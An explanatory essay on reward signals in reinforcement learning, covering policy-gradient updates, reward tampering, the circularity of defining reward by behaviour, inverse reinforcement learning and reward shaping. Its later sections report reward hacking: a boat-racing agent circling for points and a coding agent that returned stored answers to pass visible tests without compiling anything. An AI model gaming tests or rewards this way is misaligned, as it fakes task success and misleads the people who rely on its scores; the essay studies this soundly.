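# Defining the Reward Signal for a Learning Agent

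## What a reward signal is and what it does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more common. Because it gets only a score, it has to find good responses by trying them, whereas in supervised learning every training example includes the correct response. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play board games and robots to walk, and developers of large language models use it to improve the models' mathematics and coding.

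The score is called the *reward signal*, and the rule or program that computes it is the *reward function*. Choosing a reward function is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but hard for most other things people want machines to do.

Researchers call the learner the *agent* and everything it interacts with the *environment*. A very short but complete reinforcement learning problem could have an agent that is a small program. It receives the question "What is 17 times 6?" and can reply with either 102 or 112. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing, which gives each reply a probability, say 0.5 at the start. A marking script compares the reply with an answer key and sends back a reward of 1 for 102 and 0 for 112.

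Most tasks take longer. If the program first writes two lines of working and earns nothing until it replies, its rewards run 0, 0, 1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ at 0.9, the return from the start is 0.81. The return cannot be known in advance, so many algorithms also learn a *value function*, which estimates the return that will follow from each situation. If the program replies correctly 80% of the time after finishing its working, the value at that point is 0.8, and the value one line earlier is 0.72.

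Reward and value are easy to confuse, but value can work badly as a reward. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) trained an agent to find a goal square in a small grid of three rooms. They computed the value function of the best policy beforehand and gave the agent that value as its reward. The agent did no better than one given random negative rewards. It kept returning to a single square that was not the goal, apparently because it had found a loop of squares that gave it some reward on every lap. The agent learned well when they instead rewarded the *change* in value at each step, in addition to the reward for the goal. A loop then adds no net reward, since the gains and losses in value cancel out.

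### How reward changes a policy

A very simple learner stores a preference $H$ for each reply and turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(102) = \frac{e^{H_{102}}}{e^{H_{102}} + e^{H_{112}}}$$

Both preferences start at 0, which gives 0.5 for each reply. After the program has replied and received a reward $R$, it raises the preference for that reply by

$$\alpha\,(R - b)\,(1 - \pi)$$

and lowers the preference for the other reply by the same amount. Here π is the probability the reply had, α is a step size, and $b$ is a baseline, typically the average of past rewards. This is a *policy-gradient* update: on average it moves the preferences in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

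Suppose α is 0.4, the baseline is 0, and the program replies 102 and gets a reward of 1. The preference for 102 rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the preference for 112 falls by 0.2, so the probability of 102 goes from 0.50 to 0.60. If the program replies 102 again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to 0.67. The table shows the result of one update in several cases, each starting from equal probabilities.

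| Reply given | Reward | Baseline | New probability of 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 112 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 102 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 112 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 112 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

Reward therefore acts as a weight, multiplying a change that makes the reply just given more likely. A reward below the baseline reverses that change. In the last row, the answer key has a misprint, and the program moves towards the wrong reply exactly as fast as it moved towards the right one in the first row. Whether a program trained this way comes to pursue reward is a separate question.

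Averaged over both possible replies, the change in the preference for 102 is

$$\alpha\,\pi(102)\,\pi(112)\,(r_{102} - r_{112})$$

where $r_{102}$ and $r_{112}$ are the rewards for the two replies. The baseline has dropped out, and so has anything the two rewards have in common. If both replies earn 1, the average change is zero. Without a baseline each single update still favours whichever reply the program happened to give, so a run of luck can carry it some way towards one of them, but that is drift and not learning. The formula also has a practical consequence: if the program almost never replies 102, the product of the probabilities is close to zero and learning nearly stops. Reward can act only on what the policy tries.

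Large neural networks follow the same pattern:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the set of all adjustable parameters, $a$ is the action taken in situation $s$, and the gradient term is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of $a$. In a language model, θ contains billions of numbers, and each action is the choice of the next piece of text.

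None of these formulas has a term for where the reward came from. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that a well-posed problem needs only some bounded function from situations to numbers, which the theory takes as given. Barto counts this as an advantage because the same algorithms then apply to many tasks. The drawback is that the mathematics holds equally for a useless reward function and a good one.

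### Where the agent stops

In textbooks, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even if it sits inside the same casing, so a robot's motors, joints and sensors usually count as part of the environment. The boundary doesn't depend on what the agent knows, since someone can understand perfectly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Even if the arithmetic program has read every line of the marking script, the marking is part of the environment as long as the program cannot edit the script or the answer key.

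The same convention always places the computation of reward outside the agent, because that computation defines the task. If the program could set its own reward to 1 at any time, both replies would earn 1, the difference $r_{102} - r_{112}$ would be zero, and no task would remain. But this is a convention for describing problems, and it does not prevent a real machine from accessing the file where its reward function is stored.

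An animal produces its reward signals internally. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call the usual diagram, in which reward arrives from the outside world, seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate it to animal reward systems. They divide the environment into an external part, which contains the food, water and other animals, and an internal part, which consists of everything inside the animal except its learning component. The internal environment includes a *critic*, which turns sensations and bodily states into reward signals. The "agent" is then only what Barto describes as the component that handles reward-based learning, and an organism may contain several of these, each with its own reward signal.

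On this account, when an animal drinks water, the critic combines the resulting sensation with the body's current state and produces a reward signal, which is large if the animal is thirsty. The water is a reward in the everyday sense, but the reward signal is the brain's response to it. The learning component then adjusts its policy and issues a decision, which the muscles turn into movement. A pat on the head can also trigger the critic, and so can a memory, without any external event.

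All reward signals are then internal to the organism. This is consistent with the main point of the textbook rule, because the critic is still outside the part that learns. Dabney and Barto go further and place the critic inside the agent, next to an "actor" that selects actions. In their set-up, the actor learns throughout its lifetime while the critic stays fixed until the lifetime ends. A reward is independent of the learner if the component that learns cannot alter the component that scores it, even when both are inside the same animal's skin or robot's casing.

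Moving the critic inside the agent still leaves open who designed it. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, ask this about biological systems and discuss theories in which animals compare their current internal state with a desired one and find value in closing the gap. Something must then set the desired states. Evolution plausibly does this for hunger and thirst, but for a machine an engineer has to do it.

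### Intended and implemented reward

The *intended reward* is the quantity the engineer wants to be high, and the *implemented reward* is the quantity the running system computes and learns from. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) base their analysis in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* on this distinction. They note that the implemented reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer.

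Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If a programmer types a plus instead of the minus, a diamond alone in the goal area still earns 1, but a diamond and a rock together earn 2 instead of the intended 0. The agent then learns to bring rocks to the goal area, even though its learning algorithm is working correctly.

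A misprint in the code is the simplest way for the implemented reward to differ from the intended one, and anyone who inspects the code can find it. The mismatch in the arithmetic program is harder to see. Its designer may want a program that can multiply, but the script rewards one reply to one question, so a program that has only memorised 102 gets full marks even though the script contains no error. Everitt and colleagues add that a user who expects the implemented reward to match the intended one is relying, often without noticing, on certain conditions, including that the agent does not modify the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function.

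### Standard and evidence

A reward can either define success or provide evidence of it, and we need to know which it is supposed to do before we can call it mismatched. In chess, the reward for checkmate defines success. The rules make checkmate a win, so that reward can't be wrong about the game. If a buggy chess program reports a checkmate that never happened, its report is only evidence about what the rules imply. The marking script's 1 is also evidence, in this case that a reply meets a standard that existed before the script, namely that 17 times 6 is 102. Evidence can be false, and it often concerns a quantity that nobody observes directly. The learner can't tell from the number it receives whether the reward defines success or is evidence of it.

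Two sets of experiments by Singh, Barto and their collaborators pull the standard and the training signal apart. They score an agent's whole life with a *fitness function*, a stand-in for reproductive success, and train the agent on a separate reward function. Then they search for the reward function that yields the most fitness:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

where $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function $r$ in an environment drawn at random, and $F$ is fitness.

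In the 2009 experiment of Singh and colleagues, food sits in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for each time step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though thirst was not part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best direct translation of fitness into reward penalised thirst, by an amount within a narrow range. Under some reward functions, the agent stayed free of thirst for far longer but earned less fitness.

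*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a later experiment that separates reward from fitness more sharply. It replaces the food and water with two boxes. The agent must open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escapes. In one condition the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour can earn any fitness in that half. Even so, the best of some 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a closed or fully open one (−0.05). The agent spent those steps opening boxes and learning the way to them, so it was ready to eat when the food appeared.

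As expected, the winning reward function did at least as well as the direct translation of fitness, because the search included that translation among its candidates. But the winners also rewarded things that the fitness measure ignored. The experiments used toy worlds, and the advantage depends on the learner's limits, so an agent with unlimited time to explore would have less need of a reward that reflects thirst. Singh and colleagues could rank the reward functions only because they measured fitness separately, by counting meals.

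Most designers have no ready-made count to use as a reward. Many researchers accept the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas. Even if the hypothesis is true, it guarantees only that a suitable reward function exists and doesn't help designers recognise one.

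Without an answer key, the arithmetic program still needs a number after each reply. That number could come from a rule somebody writes, the program's confidence in its reply, agreement with the reply it gives most often, or a person's approval. The update can use any of these, and it will change the policy as long as the two replies earn different rewards. Whether the program gets better at arithmetic depends on what determines the difference. The general question is what must determine the reward for a learner to learn anything from it.

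## Why reward cannot be defined as whatever the system selects

Reward cannot be defined as whatever the learner selects, because that definition fits any behavior, so no choice could ever count as a mistake. It is the simplest definition to apply, since it requires only observing what the learner selects, with no separate standard of correct behavior, and it works equally well for rats and programs.

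Psychologists met this problem first. Edward Thorndike, who studied trial-and-error learning in animals, proposed the *law of effect*, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. Thorndike wanted to avoid relying on private feelings, so he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, showed how easily a critic could reword the law to say that the animal "does what it does because it does it". Postman thought the rewording a little unfair but the danger of circularity real, because Thorndike and his colleagues had made no serious attempt to check, outside their learning experiments, that their rewards were satisfying. They assumed that people found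 it satisfying to hear the word "Right" or win a little money.

### Skinner, Meehl and the second task

Suppose a hungry rat in a T-shaped maze finds sunflower seeds whenever it turns right. At first it turns right half the time, and after many runs it nearly always does. B. F. Skinner would call the seeds a *reinforcer*, meaning an event that strengthens the behaviour it follows. That the seeds are a reinforcer is a finding, since they might have had no effect. In *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5*, Skinner sees "nothing circular about classifying events in terms of their effects". The reasoning becomes circular only if the experimenter then says the rat turns right because the seeds are reinforcing, which just repeats the finding.

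Skinner is right about this, but on that reading the label only records what happened in one maze. Meehl's 1950 reply, *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, shows how the label can be more informative. Meehl imagines a Martian scientist who has never felt hunger or satisfaction and who watches the rat. A rat that turns right finds the seeds, but it also twists its body to the right, ends up near a green wall, enters a box with knots in the wood, and gets slightly closer to the North Pole. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter.

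Then the Martian tries a second task and gives the rat seeds for pressing a lever. The maze result doesn't guarantee that the rat will press more often. If it doesn't, and other experiments have already shown that rats can learn to press levers, then the seeds are not a general reinforcer. If the rat does press more often, the Martian can explain this by a property of the seeds that the maze already revealed. The explanation isn't deep, but it could have been false. Meehl compares it to explaining why a door keeps closing by pointing to the spring on the other side.

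The *Weak Law of Effect*, as Meehl calls it, is the claim that all reinforcers carry over in this way to any response the species can learn. The *Strong Law* adds that all learning requires such a reinforcer. Meehl admits that the Strong Law would be hard to refute unless it specified amounts and times.

The Weak Law has exceptions. Even with food as the reinforcer, it would be nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, because the cat would eat the liver. But if an experimenter could blame every failure on such interference, the reasoning would be circular again. Meehl prevents this by requiring separate evidence that the species can learn the response and that a specific competing response interfered.

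Even "turning right is its own reward" can pass this kind of test. Suppose a rat came to prefer right turns and the Martian found no external cause. Meehl suggests removing the bodily sensations of turning to see whether the preference still develops, or producing those sensations artificially after another movement, such as lifting a paw, to see whether the rat lifts its paw more often.

A law with content can conflict with evidence, and this one has. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which pigeons, after earning food in one place, could earn the next food only by changing places. The pigeons moved, so the food did not strengthen the response it had just followed. It seems to have acted as a signal of where the next food would be. A defender of the law could reply that the food strengthened *switching*. That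 may be true, but the reply works only if the defender specifies which response the food should strengthen before seeing what the pigeons do.

### A reward function for every policy

The circular definition is easy to write in the notation of reinforcement learning. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action that a policy takes in situation $s$, and read the reward off the policy:

$$r_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

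The policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its return in a task that never ends is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. No policy can receive more than 1 at any step, so none can have a higher return, and this policy is therefore optimal.

The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it applies equally to a chess program that plays brilliantly, one that always resigns on its first move, and one that picks the first legal move in alphabetical order. We therefore learn nothing about how a system behaves from the fact that it maximises *some* reward function. The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes a similar criticism when he calls the usual notion of value tautological.

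A similar result holds for policies that choose at random. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers a "softmax" agent, which picks each action with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to the action's value. The logarithm of this agent's own choice probabilities is a reward function that explains its behaviour perfectly. If the arithmetic program replies 102 with probability 0.8 and 112 with probability 0.2, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61, and exponentiating them gives back 0.8 and 0.2.

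These rewards are no better for training than for explanation. Paying the program 1 for whatever it has just replied teaches it nothing, because both replies then earn the same. Suppose instead that it receives 1 for whichever reply it currently favours, and that it starts out favouring 112 with probability 0.6. With a step size of 0.4, the average change in the preference for 102 is

$$0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times (0 - 1) = -0.096$$

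so the program drifts further towards the wrong reply and becomes steadily more confident in it. (Majority-vote reward, which pays a language model for matching its own most frequent answer, invites the same worry.)

The formula for $r_\pi$ causes no problem when π is someone else's policy. For example, an engineer might record a skilled mathematician's replies and reward the program for matching them. The program can then be wrong, because the mathematician's replies don't change when the program's do. The definition becomes circular when π is the policy that the reward is supposed to correct.

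### Reading reward from behaviour

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* run the usual problem backwards: they observe an agent's behaviour and try to infer its reward function. Part of the appeal is that some tasks, like scrambling an egg, are easier to demonstrate than to score. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If $R$ gives a reward for each situation, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

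$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $P_a$ is a table of the probabilities of moving between situations under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the same table for the policy's choices. The value of each situation under the policy is $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. In words, following the policy must be at least as good as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy.

If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero for every action, so every policy satisfies the condition. The same is true for any other constant. An agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything, so no behaviour can rule out indifference. This happens even though $R$ depends only on situations, which generally excludes the action-copying reward $r_\pi$.

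*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity about rewards that behavior can never resolve from ambiguity that it can. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what is optimal. These changes are harmless, like switching from dollars to cents. But suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to square *x* of a maze. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like square *y*, which lies on some of the shortest paths. We can't tell which by watching it in one maze. If the experimenter moves the walls and the mouse then goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, this shows that it likes *y* and roughly how much.

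Meehl's second task, in mathematical form, is to find one reward function that accounts for what the agent does in several environments. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment can recover the reward function as precisely as desired, except for its zero point and scale, and that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of situations. They also simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one square. No experiment can rule out the indifferent agent, so they exclude it by assumption.

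If rewards may depend on actions too, there is a further ambiguity. For any function Φ of the situation, the reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, leads to the same behaviour as $r$. The added terms cancel along the way, for the same reason that Dabney and Barto's agent gained nothing from loops once they rewarded changes in value. More data from the same environment does not help, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out. A different environment does. According to Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently and the expert acts (near-)optimally in both. Their own method chooses which environment to show the expert next, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations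 than the alternatives they tried.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when an environment has variables the agent cannot influence, observing any number of experts is still not enough to identify the reward. An agent might hate rain, but if nothing it does affects the rain, its dislike might never show in its choices.

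### Wants and mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into choices. They treat the agent as either optimal or noisy in a known way, but people are neither. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption, and without it most of the progress in inferring rewards from choices is lost.

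They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R) = \pi$. Here are four such pairs for the rat in the T-maze.

| What the rat wants | How the rat chooses |
|---|---|
| Sunflower seeds | Takes the best action for its reward |
| To avoid sunflower seeds | Takes the worst action for its reward |
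| Nothing | Turns right whatever its reward |
| To do whatever it does ($r_\pi$) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

All of these rats turn right. Testing them with a lever or a hundred further tasks wouldn't tell them apart, because each pair of planner and reward function can be extended to match whatever the rat does there. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the agent's policy, and the ambiguity remains. Guessing the wrong reward function could also have serious consequences. Whatever an assistant does on the agent's behalf, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the agent's behaviour.

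Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler hypotheses does not rule out silly ones, such as the seed-hating rat with perfectly backward judgement. They measure the simplicity of a reward-planner pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to produce the policy. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code produce the rat that wants nothing or the rat that wants whatever it does, so these pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the seed-hater is about as simple as the seed-lover.

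A realistic account of a person, on the other hand, would probably be long, because it would have to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of those buyers needs numbers for both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims about the simple pairs for any "reasonable" programming language, but they only conjecture that the realistic pair is more complex, and support this with examples like the one above.

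People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, that do not come from observation alone. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. When Alice calls, her choice fits two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want money and call because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand.

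If Alice runs an algorithm that estimates Bob's cards from the odds, looking inside her head might settle the question. But the observer would have to know that the part labelled "card estimate" really estimates cards. Beliefs are as hard to determine as wants, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much that uncertainty limits predictions of an AI system's behaviour in new conditions.

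### Assumptions that restore content

An observer can get further by restricting what the reward may depend on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) considers a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and moves one way. The hypothesised utility depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese and not on the direction it moves, which excludes the trivial explanation that the mouse wants to do whatever it does. The mouse's score measures how much better this hypothesis predicts its moves than a coin toss would. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Because a score of 0 is possible, a high score is evidence that the mouse's moves depend on where the cheese is. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so the score does not rule out the reversed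 pair.

An observer can also assume a specific planner. Economists have long done this when they estimate preferences from choices, as the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains. They typically assume that people maximise their reward plus unobserved random influences, and they often fix the reward of one reference action to remove the remaining ambiguity. The results can be useful. Researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on those preferences improved overall route quality by 16–24%.

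Success of this kind supports the assumptions but doesn't prove that the inferred reward is what travellers want. If people don't choose in the assumed way, the method still returns a reward function, but it may not be theirs, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a fit between a formal model and a system. That may be too pessimistic, because a model fitted to the mouse in one maze can still fail in the next, and whether it fails doesn't depend on the observer.

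### Sought, liked or learned from

A philosopher might object that this concerns how to *find out* what an agent's reward is, not what makes something a reward. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan follows the philosopher Timothy Schroeder in distinguishing three answers to the second question: something is a reward for an agent because it strengthens the behaviour that led to it, because the agent takes pleasure in it, or because it produces a learning signal. Tan defends the third answer.

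Tan argues against the behavioural answer using Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that cannot move but have rich feelings about the weather, such as delight in sunshine and fear of thunderstorms. Tan holds that sunshine is a reward for them even though they have no behaviour for it to strengthen. This is unlikely to persuade a determined behaviourist, who can say that the Weather Watchers like sunshine without calling it a reward.

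The evidence against defining reward as pleasure is better, because it comes from experiments. In a 1991 study, people addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose they rated as worthless, but would not do so for salt water. In another experiment, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat without the tongue and paw movements that normally accompany pleasure. Evidently, wanting can occur without liking. But Tan calls the weak dose a reward because people worked for it, so the argument against pleasure relies on seeking as evidence of reward.

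Tan supports the learning-signal answer with an experiment in which researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated a brain region that releases dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised so that it processed that tone better, but it did not reorganise when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors. The researchers could therefore identify the signal and switch it off without first observing what the rats preferred, which was not possible with Thorndike's satisfiers. The answer would become empty again if "learning signal" meant any cause of any change in the brain.

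For machines, the third answer is true almost by definition, because the reward signal is the number the algorithm learns from. An engineer can use this answer to find the reward in a running system, but not to decide what the number should measure.

### A test for circularity

Anyone who proposes a definition of reward should therefore be able to explain how the learner's selection could be wrong by that definition, and what would show it. If reward is defined as whatever the learner selects, no selection can be wrong, and the definition is circular.

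If the right reply is defined as the one the program gives most often, only departures from its usual reply can be wrong. Training produces that usual reply, so the policy the learner settles into can never count as wrong under this definition.

The second question identifies definitions that allow for error in principle but give no way to detect it. Someone might define the right reply as the one the program would give after unlimited reflection. The program's current reply could then be wrong, but no one could show this without carrying out or approximating that reflection.

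A reward that comes from inside the learner's body can pass this test. A thirsty rat that keeps pressing a dry lever is making a mistake by the standard of its own thirst, and an experimenter can show this by measuring how dehydrated it is. A reward can pass the test and still be a bad one. The arithmetic program's misprinted answer key passes because it marks 102 as wrong and anyone can look up its entries. But a person can find the misprint by doing the arithmetic, and there would be no such error to find if every reply the program gave counted as right.

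## Rewards written by hand: proxies, bonuses and the limits of a single number

A reward rule that a programmer writes in advance isn't circular, because the learner's choices don't change it. But the rule usually measures a *proxy*, something close to what the programmer wanted, and a learner that optimizes a proxy hard enough can raise it without achieving the programmer's goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just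 as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The score looked like a good measure because people who race hit targets on their way to the finish, so among their runs a higher score probably did go with a better race. But the agent searched among everything a boat can do, including things no racer had a reason to try. It stayed within the rules of the game and didn't tamper with the computation of its reward, which is a separate problem.

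*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how general this difficulty is. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other, as the change from racing to circling does. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, then every pair is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, so no useful but imperfect proxy is unhackable across all policies. Unhackable pairs do exist when only a limited set of policies is possible, and a designer who has only watched people race has seen roughly such a set.

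### Tests as a reward for code

Software seems to offer a better proxy, since automated tests check whether a program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines how far coding agents can satisfy tests without doing the task. It contains 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can see one set of tests, which checks features one at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination and requires nothing beyond the written specification.

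One task was to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. An agent produced a program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers without translating any code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure favoured attempts with higher visible scores, so it selected the program with stored answers over the real compiler.

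Here the score guided a search among programs and didn't change the model that wrote them. A training algorithm given the same score would also favour the fake, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) notes that successful cheating during training makes later cheating more likely.

Such blatant cases were rare. More often the agent wrote parts that worked separately but failed together, like a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. "Hacking" is too strong a word for this, but such code can score as well on the visible tests as code that works. Adding visible tests didn't reliably help. Tests that combined features cut the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

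Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that stronger models generally cheated more on tasks whose tests were impossible to pass without cheating. These findings may be compatible, because the ability that lets a stronger model complete more of the real work when the work is possible also helps it find a way round the tests when it isn't.

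### Bonuses for progress

A reward that measures exactly what the designer wants is often too infrequent for an agent to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues write that experts usually replace it with a more frequent reward, which they find by trial and error. This can make learning much faster. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, reports that when OpenAI trained an agent to play the video game Dota on wins and losses alone, it learned about ten times more slowly than with a mixture of signals from the game.

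Adding rewards also introduces new mistakes, though. Mathewson also describes a racing agent from Sony that earned reward for its speed around the track. The agent learned to follow any car that was fast enough, since overtaking risked a crash, so Sony had to add a reward for passing.

An agent given a bonus for progress towards a goal can collect more reward by never reaching it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

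Suppose an agent stands in a corridor two steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the task. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step closer, and stepping away costs nothing. An agent that keeps stepping forward and back collects bonuses of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Without discounting, the total grows for ever. With γ at 0.9 it is

$$1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

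Walking straight to the goal earns 1.9 in bonuses and 0.9 for arriving, or 2.8 altogether. The agent should therefore never arrive.

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, considers giving a reward of 0 for a step closer and −1 for any other step. The agent then no longer gains by pacing. The change only subtracts 1 from every reward, which would make no difference if all runs lasted equally long, but it matters here because the agent decides when the run ends. Knox still counts the new rule as a mistake because it penalises departures from the route the designer had in mind. If someone moves the goal, or the designer was wrong about the route, the penalties discourage steps the agent should take.

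### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, built a bonus that never changes which policy is best out of the same Φ terms that behaviour in one environment can't reveal. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can express a guess about how promising the situation is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

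$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the original reward. Over a run of $N$ steps, the discounted bonuses are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second term contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so they cancel. The same happens to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and to every later potential except the last. The sum collapses, or *telescopes*, to

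$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term shrinks to zero in a run that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the run ends at a goal with potential 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total from the bonuses, so the original reward determines which policy is best.

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −2 at the start, −1 one step closer and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. The step back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, which is discounted to −0.72. One lap, forward and back, therefore earns 0.38. Each later lap earns 0.81 times as much as the one before, so repeating the lap forever earns 0.38 / 0.19 = 2. The table gives the discounted totals for three ways of behaving.

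| Behaviour | Bonus of 1 per step closer | Potential-based bonus | Reward for arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| Paces for ever | 5.26 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Stands still for ever | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

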